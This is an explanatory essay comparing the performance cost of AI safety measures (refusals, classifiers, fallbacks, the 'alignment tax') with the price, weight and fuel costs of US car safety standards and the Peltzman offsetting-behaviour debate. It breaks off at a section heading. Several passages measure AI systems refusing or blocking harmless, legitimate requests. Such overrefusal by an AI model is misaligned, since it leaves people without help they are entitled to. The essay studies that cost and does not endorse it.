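# The Capability Cost of Safety Requirements: AI Systems Compared with Cars

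## What the capability cost of a safety requirement is

A safety requirement is a rule, set by a legislature or by the maker, that a product must meet to reduce harm. Meeting it can make the product slower, more expensive, heavier or less able. The *capability cost* of a safety requirement is the useful performance that a system loses by meeting it, compared with the same system without the requirement. Economists and engineers have about sixty years of evidence on such costs for cars. For AI systems, researchers mostly call this cost an *alignment tax* or a *safety tax*, and the best measurements date from 2025 and 2026. The practical questions are how large the cost is for systems in use and whether it shrinks over time.

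The AI company Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Comparing the two shows the capability cost of those safeguards almost in isolation. For example, a scientist who asks a harmless question about a virus may get a worse answer from Fable than from Mythos. Most use is unaffected. When the first version of Fable came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

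### The parts of a deployed AI system

Developers first train the model behind a chatbot to predict text, using billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, produces a *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information and can continue a passage but is not yet trained to be helpful. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they do not. Safety training, in which the model learns to decline certain requests, usually happens at this stage too. An answer that declines a request is called a *refusal*.

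People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers can add a *safety classifier* to a system. This is a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. A system with a *fallback* passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic had Fable 5 pass such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told the user whenever this happened.

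Researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure what a model can do. Benchmarks of knowledge or mathematics contain few requests that a model might refuse, so refusals have to be measured separately. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested models on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, and separately gave them harmless requests from a public dataset. Another AI model sorted each answer to these requests as helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Partial and full refusals of harmless requests both count as overrefusal. A model could lose no benchmark points and still refuse a tenth of its users' legitimate questions, so comparing benchmark scores alone can miss much of the capability cost.

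### The formula and its variants

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give the standard formula. In words, it is

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training,

with both scores from the same suite of general tests. A model that scores 70 before and 67 after has paid a tax of 3 points. A negative tax means that the model improved. The entry LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, on an online forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place, uses the term more broadly, for the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, and counts developer time and computing as well as performance. It also marks the two ends of the scale. With "no tax", a developer gives up nothing by aligning the system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "max tax", alignment destroys all of the system's performance.

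The formula doesn't specify which tests to use, and the result can be positive or negative depending on the choice. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to refuse in a psychologically informed way, for instance by pointing a person in distress to outside help. After the fine-tuning, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell by about 4 points. Its score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, rose by 3. The tax is therefore about 4 points on MMLU alone, but about half a point when averaged over the two tests.

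Some researchers do not let gains count at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, study models that reason at length before answering, and define the safety tax on reasoning as

tax = max(0, score before − score after).

If reasoning improves during safety training, the tax is recorded as zero rather than as a negative number. This works for detecting damage, but it overstates the average tax across several tests when some scores improve. Applied to each test separately, the rule would give the *PsychoSafe* model taxes of 4 and 0 points, an average of 2, while the plain difference for the same scores averages 0.5.

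Estimates of small taxes also need error bars, which they often lack. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that a small difference between two scores may be no larger than the effect of prompt wording, or of test questions that leaked into the training data. It cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reported tax of one point with no estimate of the noise is compatible with no tax and probably with a small gain.

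### Compared with what?

The definition requires two systems that are alike except for the safeguard. Such pairs are scarce, and researchers have used at least three stand-ins for the system without the safeguard: the base model, a *helpful-only* model (one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse), and the finished model with its filters off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model is given the same test at each of the following stages.

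| Stage | Score | Tax of the deployed system against this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | −17 |
| Helpful-only model | 72 | 5 |
| Safety-trained model, filters off | 70 | 3 |
| Deployed system, filters on | 67 | – |

All three figures in the last column are correct. Alignment appears to improve capability greatly when the baseline is the base model, but it lowers capability by 5 points when the baseline is the helpful-only model. Safety training accounts for 2 of those points and the filters for 3.

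Real comparisons with base models do show a strongly negative capability cost. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, notes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, an early product of post-training, to those of the base model GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This is a good argument for post-training but weak evidence about safety requirements, because the same training taught the model to follow instructions, which accounts for most of what users liked. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have a cost of their own.

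The helpful-only model is the better baseline for measuring the total cost of safety, but outsiders seldom have one. They have only the finished models that companies release, usually without saying what safety training the models received. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) faced this problem. Refusal behavior varied widely among the released models it tested, and one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. Treating such a model as "safety-trained" in a comparison would understate the capability cost, because the model refuses relatively few harmful requests. The researchers therefore did their main analysis on base models, which they could train themselves under known conditions.

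The opposite problem arises when the "before" model is already partly safe. The formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts from the pre-trained model, but the experiments of Sun and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their makers had already post-trained. Such an experiment measures the cost of one more round of safety training. When developers build safety into pre-training itself, there is no earlier snapshot of the model without it, so they have to train a second model for the comparison.

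A company can build a matched pair of models by paying for two training runs. OpenAI did so for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which compares two models with the same architecture, pre-training data and post-training, except that one learned to refuse and the other learned to give the most useful answer that stays within safety limits. The paper also compares two commercial models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but these differ in so many other ways that OpenAI calls the pair a less clean test. The matched pair can show which of the two safety methods reduces capability more, but not how much either reduces it compared with no safety training.

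The comparison is much easier for the filters, because a developer can switch them off without retraining the model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a gap of 5.1 points in Anthropic's own results between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two share the same weights (the numbers set by training), so the safeguards around the model are the natural explanation for a gap of that size. But the comparison leaves out any skill that both lost in safety training.

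### Leike's three taxes

Leike's essay distinguishes three taxes that a safeguard can impose. A *performance tax* is a loss of performance relative to an unaligned baseline, which corresponds to capability cost as defined above. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to the people who rate its answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

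*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives rough estimates for the second and third taxes, development and time. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that effort did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a smaller share of the total, though in practice larger models justify larger safety teams. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to continue automatically, because more capable models would at some point need new techniques, especially for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and these would require new development work.

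Which tax matters most depends on the setting. Where companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily, Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. AI systems that a laboratory uses for alignment research don't have to compete for customers, so their performance tax could be ten or even a hundred times the original cost without being decisive. Delay is still harmful in this setting because safety research has to keep up with the models.

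#### From lost performance to extra computing

It is unclear what a benchmark point is worth, so Leike proposes converting lost points into extra computing. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model at a lower level, Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more computing each time it runs to reach Z, the alignment tax is T%.

One way to spend the extra computing is *best-of-n*: the model produces n answers and the system keeps the best one. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. The essay multiplies 4 by 10% and arrives at 40%. By the convention of the first example, that is too high. On nine tasks in ten the model runs once, and on the tenth it runs four times, so the average number of runs per task is

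0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3,

and the tax is 30%. The figure of 40% includes the one run that the unaligned model would have needed on the hard tasks anyway. Counted that way, best-of-2 on every task would be a tax of 200%. A later passage in the same essay supports the lower figure: there, alignment work that costs 1% of a new system's development budget, with a tax of 1,000%, comes to 11%, which is the original 1% plus ten times as much again. In general, if a share q of tasks needs best-of-n and the rest need a single run, the tax is q × (n − 1).

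This unit is attractive because computing has a market price, so a company can compare the tax with its other costs. Using it means assuming that more computing can restore the lost performance. The system must also have some way to recognize the best of its answers, which itself takes computing. The assumption is often reasonable for a small loss of skill, but it fails for a refusal. If the model declines a request every time, more attempts don't help, and no finite T restores what the user has lost.

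### Three costs, and a loss of benefit

Leike categorizes costs by what the developer gives up. Sorting them by where they occur in the system is also useful, because the location affects who bears a cost and how to measure it.

Some capability costs are in the model's weights. If safety training has made a model worse at algebra, the model is worse at algebra for everyone who uses it, including people who download it and run it without any filter. Benchmarks can detect this if there is a good baseline for comparison.

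A safety requirement can also make a system slower or more expensive to run without changing its answers, so tests of answer quality won't detect the difference. For example, a classifier that reads every request uses processors and electricity and may delay the answer, even when it blocks nothing. The extra computation is usually measured as *compute overhead*, a percentage of the computation needed to run the model alone.

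Safety requirements can also restrict what users may ask. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts this as a performance tax and notes that competitors with fewer restrictions were more widely adopted, but cautions that they also differed in other ways. Such restrictions affect some users much more than others. Suppose a classifier sends 5% of requests to a fallback model, and that on those requests the main model would succeed 80% of the time and the fallback 60%. The average success rate across all requests falls by one percentage point (5% of 20), but it falls by 20 points for a user whose work lies entirely in the blocked area. Benchmarks can also fall in a blocked area. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% for Fable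 5 on one test, ProgramBench.

A classifier blocks harmless requests for two reasons. Some are *false positives*, which it blocks by mistake. Others fall within a *safety margin*, a range of probably harmless requests that the developer deliberately sets it to block because they are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but a wider safety margin because the newer model is more skilled at cybersecurity. The distinction matters for forecasts because better engineering reduces false positives, while the safety margin depends on how much risk the developer will accept and can grow as models improve.

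People who feel protected may take more risks, which economists call *offsetting behavior*. Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that drivers respond to safety rules in this way. Offsetting behavior reduces the safety benefit of a requirement, but it is not a capability cost. If a driver goes faster because the car has seat belts, the car can still do everything it did before, and the driver gets a shorter trip.

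It still belongs in the accounts, because it changes the price of safety. Call the capability cost C, and let E be the *engineering effect*, the harm that a device would prevent if nobody changed their behavior. If offsetting behavior cancels a share s of that effect, the cost of each unit of harm prevented is

C ÷ (E × (1 − s)).

Suppose a device would prevent 100 deaths, but people drive less carefully because of it and cause 40 more. The device costs the same but prevents only 60 deaths on net, so the cost per death prevented is about 1.67 times what the engineers had planned. If s reaches 1, the requirement adds no safety. A programmer who stops checking an AI system's code because a filter has supposedly screened it would be offsetting the filter's benefit in the same way. Whether people do this often enough to matter is an empirical question, and measuring C can't answer it.

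### The same quantities in cars

For cars, the costs of a safety requirement show up mainly in price, weight, fuel and speed. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| In a car | Effect of a safety requirement | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Parts, design and testing make the car dearer | Development cost, which the developer may pass on to users |
| Weight | Beams and airbags add mass that the car carries on every trip | Skill lost in safety training, which affects every user of the model |
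| Fuel | The car burns more to move the extra mass | Compute overhead |
| Speed | Extra mass slows acceleration; a limiter caps top speed | Slower answers; refusals and fallbacks |

The match is loose, and the rows overlap. Added weight makes a car burn more fuel, so anyone who prices the weight and then adds the fuel risks counting the same cost twice. The same risk applies to a lost benchmark score and the computing that would make up for it. Cars are easier in one respect, because an engineer can take a safety device apart, weigh the pieces and work out what each one cost to make.

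## What safety standards added to the price, weight and fuel use of cars

Until the mid-1960s, American carmakers largely decided how much safety to build into their cars, although several states required lap belts in the front seats. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act because road deaths and injuries were rising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017). President Lyndon Johnson signed the Act on September 9, 1966, and the first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) took effect on January 1, 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet them. Most standards specify a result, such as a glove box that stays shut in a frontal crash, and leave the design to the manufacturer.

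The first standards covered equipment that some or all cars already had. Every car had a windshield defroster, for example, while other required features were still spreading through the market, including padded instrument panels, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, brakes with a backup hydraulic circuit, side marker lamps, and front shoulder belts. Safety equipment that had not been universal in 1965 added about $352, in 2019 dollars, and 34 pounds to the average 1968 car. NHTSA later estimated that manufacturers had added nearly three quarters of that value voluntarily.

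### How NHTSA takes a car apart to price a rule

NHTSA began to evaluate the cost of its standards in 1975. Tarbet (2004), in *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, brought the results together for model years 1968 to 2001. Simons (2017) extended the series to 2012, and Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, extended it to 2019. All three rest mainly on teardown studies, which work like this:

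1. A contractor chooses car models that sell more than 50,000 a year. If the standard changed existing parts, the contractor buys those parts from the same model before and after the change.
2. The contractor dismantles each system into its smallest parts, weighs them, and works out what they are made of and how the factory made them.
3. For each part, the contractor estimates the cost of material, labor and machine time.
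4. The contractor compares the two versions and sets aside changes made for styling or to save money. The remaining difference is the effect of the standard.
5. NHTSA multiplies the manufacturing cost by 1.51 to estimate what the buyer pays.

The factor of 1.51 comes from company accounts. Costs that vary with production make up about 74% of a carmaker's sales revenue, so the wholesale price is about 1.36 times those costs. Dealers add about 11%, which brings the factor to 1.51 (1.36 × 1.11). A part that costs $100 to make therefore adds an estimated $151 to a car's retail price. If only half of new cars have the part, it adds $75.50 to the average price. Simons also adjusts for the tendency of parts to become cheaper as factories gain experience.

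The fourth step depends most on judgment. When NHTSA first regulated roof strength, some models were due for a redesign in the same year, and the contractor's figures included the cost of the new styling. Simons corrects for such cases where possible. The fifth step has a different weakness, because carmakers set prices by what buyers will pay and may recover the cost of an air bag in a small car from the buyers of large ones. The result is an estimate of what a standard would add to the price if makers passed on its cost in the usual proportion, not an observed increase.

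### Dollars and pounds per car

Simons estimates that safety equipment not found in every 1965 car added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average 2019 passenger car, or 9.2% of its price and 7.2% of its weight. For light trucks, which include pickups, vans and SUVs, the figures are $2,269 and 207 pounds, or 5.9% of the price and 4.8% of the weight. Six groups of equipment account for about two thirds of the cost in cars.

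| Equipment in the average 2019 car | Cost | Weight (lb) | Part of the cost due to the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes and electronic stability control | $505 | 12.5 | $175 |
| Frontal air bags | $365 | 12.8 | $365 |
| Side air bags and window curtains | $274 | 15.8 | $200 |
| Seat belts | $206 | 19.9 | $80 |
| Tire pressure monitors | $156 | 1.5 | $152 |
| Stronger sides and padding for the side crash test | $145 | 39.0 | $128 |

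The added cost and weight come mostly from different equipment. Antilock brakes, stability control (which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid) and tire pressure monitors make up 27% of the cost but only 6% of the weight. Door beams, reinforced sides and the stronger roofs that NHTSA later required make up 13% of the cost and 41% of the weight. A single figure for "the cost of safety" would hide this difference, which matters because heavy equipment adds to the buyer's fuel bills as well as the purchase price.

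The last column of the table depends on a guess about what manufacturers would have done without the rules. Simons treats equipment as voluntary up to the share of cars that had it in the last model year before NHTSA formally proposed a standard. If 30% of cars had a device in that year and all cars have it now, Simons attributes the other 70% to the standard. By this method, the standards added $1,604 and 165 pounds to the average 2019 car, or about 6% of its price and 5% of its weight. These figures are closer than the full totals to capability cost as defined above, because they compare the car with one built without the requirement. They are probably somewhat high for popular equipment, because the method assumes that voluntary adoption would have stopped in the year of the proposal.

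Earlier estimates were much lower. NHTSA's *Mineta Announces Study* (2005) put the added cost at about $839 and the added weight at 125 pounds, compared with cars from before 1968. The newer total is higher partly because of inflation and partly because it includes many standards that came later. In 2019 dollars, the total for cars fell slightly between 1976 and 1985, when no major new standard took effect, then passed $1,000 in 1992 and $2,000 in 2008.

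Even the latest totals leave out some costs. Simons excludes changes to the car's frame for frontal crash tests, because makers redesign frames constantly and for many reasons, including fuel economy. Some of those changes were not responses to federal standards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that go beyond federal requirements. Simons also excludes repairs and replacements, and technologies that NHTSA had not proposed to require by January 2021. The most important of these technologies is automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when a collision is imminent. NHTSA adopted a rule on it in 2024.

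### From weight to fuel

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, estimate the effect of added weight on fuel economy with a simple formula:

fuel economy with the equipment = fuel economy without it × (weight without it ÷ weight with it)^0.8.

For small changes, 1% more weight lowers fuel economy by about 0.8%. The average 2019 car weighed 3,565 pounds in government fuel tests and would have weighed 3,326 without the 239 pounds of safety equipment. Its fuel economy without that weight would have been 31.61 miles per gallon, so with it the formula gives

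31.61 × (3,326 ÷ 3,565)^0.8 = 29.90 miles per gallon.

A new car covers about 14,700 miles in its first year. It would use 465.0 gallons at the higher fuel economy figure and 491.6 at the lower one. The difference is 26.6 gallons, or about $57 at the 2019 pre-tax price of $2.14 per gallon. Simons and colleagues give the difference as 35.6 gallons and $76, apparently because of a subtraction error. Cars get about 20% fewer miles per gallon on the road than in laboratory tests, according to the study's formula. With that correction, the extra fuel is about 33 gallons, or $71.

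The same calculation over the car's expected lifetime of 179,398 miles gives about 406 gallons. At the 2019 price, without discounting later years, that is roughly $870, or more than a third of what the equipment added to the purchase price. A buyer pays both, so it makes sense to add them.

Simons and colleagues estimate that the extra fuel cost $1.4 billion nationwide in 2019, while the equipment in new vehicles cost $36.7 billion. The fuel figure looks too low. In their worked example, each new light truck uses about $56 of extra fuel in its first year. People bought 11.8 million light trucks of model year 2019, so that model year alone would account for about $660 million. Yet the published total for light trucks of every age is $692 million. The true fuel cost may well be several times the published one, though still much smaller than the cost of the equipment.

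### How much of the extra weight is safety?

Cars also gained weight for reasons unrelated to safety, and the tables in the same study can be used to roughly separate that weight from the weight of safety equipment. The average new car weighed 184 pounds less in 2019 than in 1968, although it carried about 205 pounds more safety equipment. Cars shrank in the late 1970s and early 1980s and then grew again.

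| Average new vehicle | 1987 (lb) | 2019 (lb) | Growth (lb) | Growth in safety equipment (lb) | Safety share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 3,035 | 3,565 | 530 | 156 | 29% |
| Light truck | 3,718 | 4,628 | 910 | 161 | 18% |

1987 is a natural starting year because it was the low point for car weight, but a different starting year would give a different share. Counting only the equipment due to the standards lowers the share for cars to about 22%, while including the missing frame reinforcements would raise it. Either way, most of the weight growth came from things outside NHTSA's equipment totals, such as larger bodies, bigger engines and comfort features. These figures don't show how much each of those contributed.

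Buyers' choice of trucks over cars added more weight than safety equipment did, and no standard required that choice. Passenger cars' share of sales fell from about two thirds in model year 1987 to 28% in 2019. The average 2019 light truck was more than 1,000 pounds heavier than the average car. That difference was over four times the weight of all the safety equipment in the car.

Cars became more efficient despite the added weight of safety equipment. Average fuel economy for new cars rose from 23.8 to 29.9 miles per gallon between 1987 and 2019. Without any of the safety equipment, the 2019 figure would have been 31.6. Improvements elsewhere in the car more than made up for the added weight, so its effect on fuel use is easy to miss.

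### The cost of a life saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Kahane's model starts from a census of actual road deaths and uses NHTSA's previously published estimates of how much each technology reduces the risk of death to calculate how many people would have died without the equipment. For example, if 80 people died in cars with a single device that cuts the risk by 20%, 100 would have died without it, so the device saved 20 lives.

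Dividing cost by lives saved gives different answers depending on the period:

| Period | Cost (2019 dollars) | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $38.7 billion | 27,621 | $1.40 million |
| 2019 | $38.1 billion | 40,099 | $0.95 million |
| 1968–2019 | $1,050 billion | about 860,000 | $1.22 million |

The costs and the 2019 figure for lives saved are from Simons and colleagues. The total for lives saved over the whole period is from NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. Kahane's older *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* gives $544,482 per life saved for 2002, in 2002 dollars, but it covers only a core group of technologies and leaves out the cost of fuel.

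The cost per life saved in a single year is hard to interpret because the costs and benefits belong to different vehicles. Buyers pay for safety equipment when a car is new, but it protects people for as long as the car is on the road, so most of the lives saved in 2019 were due to equipment bought earlier. This affects the figure for the whole period less, though that figure still includes the full price of equipment in recent cars that have most of their useful life ahead of them. Counting only what NHTSA attributes to the standards gives a similar figure for 2019, $0.85 million per life.

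For comparison, Simons and colleagues value a prevented death at $11.3 million, most of it for lost years and quality of life. Medical bills, lost work and other economic losses account for $1.6 million of that. The equipment therefore costs less per life saved than the economic losses from one death, even without counting the 1.9 million injuries it prevented in 2019. The fuel figure is doubtful, but even if fuel had cost $10 billion in 2019 instead of $1.4 billion, the cost per life saved would have been about $1.17 million.

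The cost per life saved differs greatly between devices. NHTSA credited seat belts with more than half of all the lives saved between 1960 and 2002, yet belts make up only about 8% of the cost of safety equipment in a 2019 car. Much of their benefit depended on people choosing, or being required, to wear them. Belt use rose from under 15% in 1983 to over 80% in 2007, and the cost figures exclude the publicity campaigns that encouraged it. A new device could easily cost far more per life saved than the average, so the average is a poor guide to whether the next standard is worthwhile.

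The number of lives saved is the larger uncertainty. Kahane's model applies a fixed percentage to each device and takes the crashes that occurred as given, so its estimate is close to the engineering effect. If drivers responded by taking more risks, as Peltzman argued, some of those crashes would not have happened in less protected cars, and the number of lives saved would be smaller. If that extra risk offset 50% of the lives saved, the 2019 cost per life would double to $1.9 million. The offset would have to reach about 90% for the cost to exceed the $11.3 million at which NHTSA values a life.

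## Peltzman's argument that drivers offset safety rules

Kahane's estimate of lives saved takes the crashes that occurred as given. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption, arguing that people in safer cars drive less carefully and have more crashes. Economists now call this behavior the *Peltzman effect*. The most confident conclusion of his article, "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation", was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which would mean that drivers offset all of the benefit, not just some of it.

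Peltzman was a professor at the University of Chicago and an editor of the *Journal of Political Economy*, which published the article. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that a *Business Week* piece that June focused heavily on this work. The basic idea dates back at least to 1949, in a passage by R. J. Smeed that Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, quotes. Smeed expected drivers to use up some of the benefit of better roads by going faster, but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always return exactly to its earlier level. Peltzman added a full economic argument for why drivers would respond this way and a statistical test in which the benefit seemed to vanish.

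### How a safer car changes the driver's choice

Peltzman compared driving to the choice between leisure and income, in which a person can have more of one only by giving up some of the other. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. Driving fast, passing slower cars or using a phone at the wheel gains the driver something, such as time, ease or excitement. Peltzman's term for this is *driving intensity*.
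2. More intensity makes a crash more likely.
3. The driver weighs the gain against the expected loss, which is the chance of a crash times the harm it would do to the driver.
4. A device that makes crashes less deadly reduces that harm, so extra intensity costs the driver less.
5. People take more of something when its price falls, so the driver takes more risk and has more crashes.

In symbols, let *i* be driving intensity, B(i) its value to the driver, p(i) the chance of a crash, and L the driver's loss in a crash. The driver picks the *i* that maximizes

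B(i) − p(i) × L.

The driver's best choice is the intensity at which a little more would add as much expected loss as value. A safety device lowers L, so at the old speed the extra value of going faster exceeds the extra expected loss. The driver then speeds up until the two are equal again.

The economist Armen Alchian illustrated the idea by imagining a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart. People would surely tailgate less. The example makes it plausible that drivers take less care when they are safer, but it is little help in estimating how they respond to a padded dashboard, because few drivers think about their dashboard when they choose a speed. Step 4 requires drivers to notice that they are safer. Evans expects almost no response to the beams inside car doors, because most people don't know about them, but he expects some response to seat belts, which people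 see and touch on every trip.

### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

The number of deaths is the number of crashes times the deaths per crash. Suppose a device lowers deaths per crash by a share *e*, and drivers respond by having a share *a* more crashes. Then

deaths after ÷ deaths before = (1 + a) × (1 − e),

and the share of the engineering effect that drivers cancel is

s = a × (1 − e) ÷ e.

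If a device cuts deaths per crash by 20% but crashes rise by 10%, deaths fall to 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 of their old level. Deaths have fallen by 12% instead of 20%, so drivers have offset 40% of the benefit. Crashes would have to rise by 25% to offset all of it, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.

| Increase in crashes | Change in deaths | Share of the benefit offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20% | 0% |
| 5% | −16% | 20% |
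| 10% | −12% | 40% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | +4% | 120% |

The last row is a perverse effect, in which the device increases deaths. Evans's chapter also covers the opposite case. Fastening a belt might remind drivers that crashes happen and make them drive more carefully. Then *s* would be negative, and the device would save more lives than engineers predicted.

When pedestrians are counted, a smaller increase in crashes is enough for full offset, because a device inside the car doesn't protect them. Suppose 80 of every 100 people killed are in cars and 20 are on foot. With the same device and 10% more crashes of every kind, deaths in cars fall from 80 to 70.4, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 22. The total falls by 7.6 instead of the 16 engineers expected, so the extra crashes offset just over half of the benefit. An increase in crashes of about 19% would cancel all of it.

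The theory doesn't require the offset to be complete, but LibreTexts gives a model in which it is. The driver faces an accident risk *r* between 0 and 1, intensity equals S × r, where S measures how safe the car is, and the driver maximizes (1 − r) × intensity. When S is 1, the best choice is a risk of 50%. If S doubles, the driver doubles the intensity and keeps the risk at 50%, whereas an engineer would expect the risk to halve to 25%. This result comes from the formula for the driver's preferences. Substituting for intensity gives S × r × (1 − r), and since S only multiplies the whole expression, it doesn't affect the best *r*. Other preferences would give a partial offset, and according to LibreTexts, only data can show which is right.

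On Econlib, the economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, compares drivers to shoppers. People buy more of a good when its price falls, but their total spending on it does not always rise. Expected deaths correspond to total spending, because they equal the danger of each crash times the number of crashes. Deaths stay the same only if crashes rise enough to fully offset the fall in danger.

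Drivers may not respond so strongly, because in a crash they also risk injuries, repair bills, fines and higher insurance premiums. If the risk of death made up half of a driver's expected loss and a device changed nothing else, cutting deaths per crash by 20% would reduce the expected loss from more intense driving by only 10%. For a complete offset, drivers would have to respond to that 10% reduction with 25% more crashes. Some devices also reduce injuries, which weakens this objection, but in theory a partial offset seems more likely than a complete one.

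### The 1975 study

Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the federal standards. He fitted an equation to annual US death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the standards, using six explanatory variables: the cost of accidents, income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of young drivers, and a time trend. He then put the actual values of these variables for 1966 to 1972 into the equation to project what death rates would have been if the earlier pattern had continued. He took the difference between the projected and actual rates as his estimate of the effect of regulation.

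For comparison, Peltzman used an estimate from engineering studies that annual deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices. By that estimate, the devices would cut deaths by about 17% (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). The actual death rate showed no such fall below the projection. According to the article's abstract, which LibreTexts reprints, the offsets were "virtually complete".

The breakdown of deaths by type of victim is better evidence that driving changed than the unchanged total is. The total may have stayed the same because most Americans did not wear seat belts in those years, so the devices did less than engineers hoped. But fewer people died inside cars than the equation projected, while more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. Since unused belts cannot explain the extra pedestrian deaths, they are better explained by faster or less attentive driving.

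This pattern appeared only in the national figures over time. When Peltzman compared states with one another, he did not find fewer deaths in cars offset by more pedestrian deaths. The most distinctive evidence for offsetting behavior therefore came from a single short series of annual totals.

### Ten years of criticism and re-estimation

H. C. Joksch criticized Peltzman's argument in *Accident Analysis and Prevention* in 1976, and Peltzman replied in the same volume. Critics at the time commonly objected that accident statistics from the years after regulation could not prove that the rules had failed.

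Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the evidence on victims outside the car. Peltzman had compared deaths among car occupants with deaths among everyone else, a group that included motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists. An increase in motorcycling would raise deaths in that group even if car drivers behaved as before, and in Peltzman's figures those deaths would look like the result of riskier driving. Robertson also objected to several variables that Peltzman used in place of things he could not measure directly. After adjusting for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved and removing those variables, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants and had no effect on pedestrian deaths.

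This criticism is serious because the rise in deaths outside the car was the evidence that distinguished offsetting behavior from devices that simply didn't work. But Peltzman published another reply, and several other researchers reached conclusions similar to those of the 1975 study. Graham and Garber (1984) reviewed the main studies in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* and reported that many researchers still thought the standards had failed to save lives.

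Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, returned to time-series data and found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. This supports Peltzman's account of how drivers behave but contradicts the finding that regulation saved no lives. Crandall and Graham thought the key question for policy was how much offsetting occurs.

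A year later, Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. The new estimates strongly indicated that the standards had reduced traffic deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behavior. Within ten years, researchers using much the same method had found different offsets, ranging from complete to partial to close to zero.

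### Two studies from the 1990s

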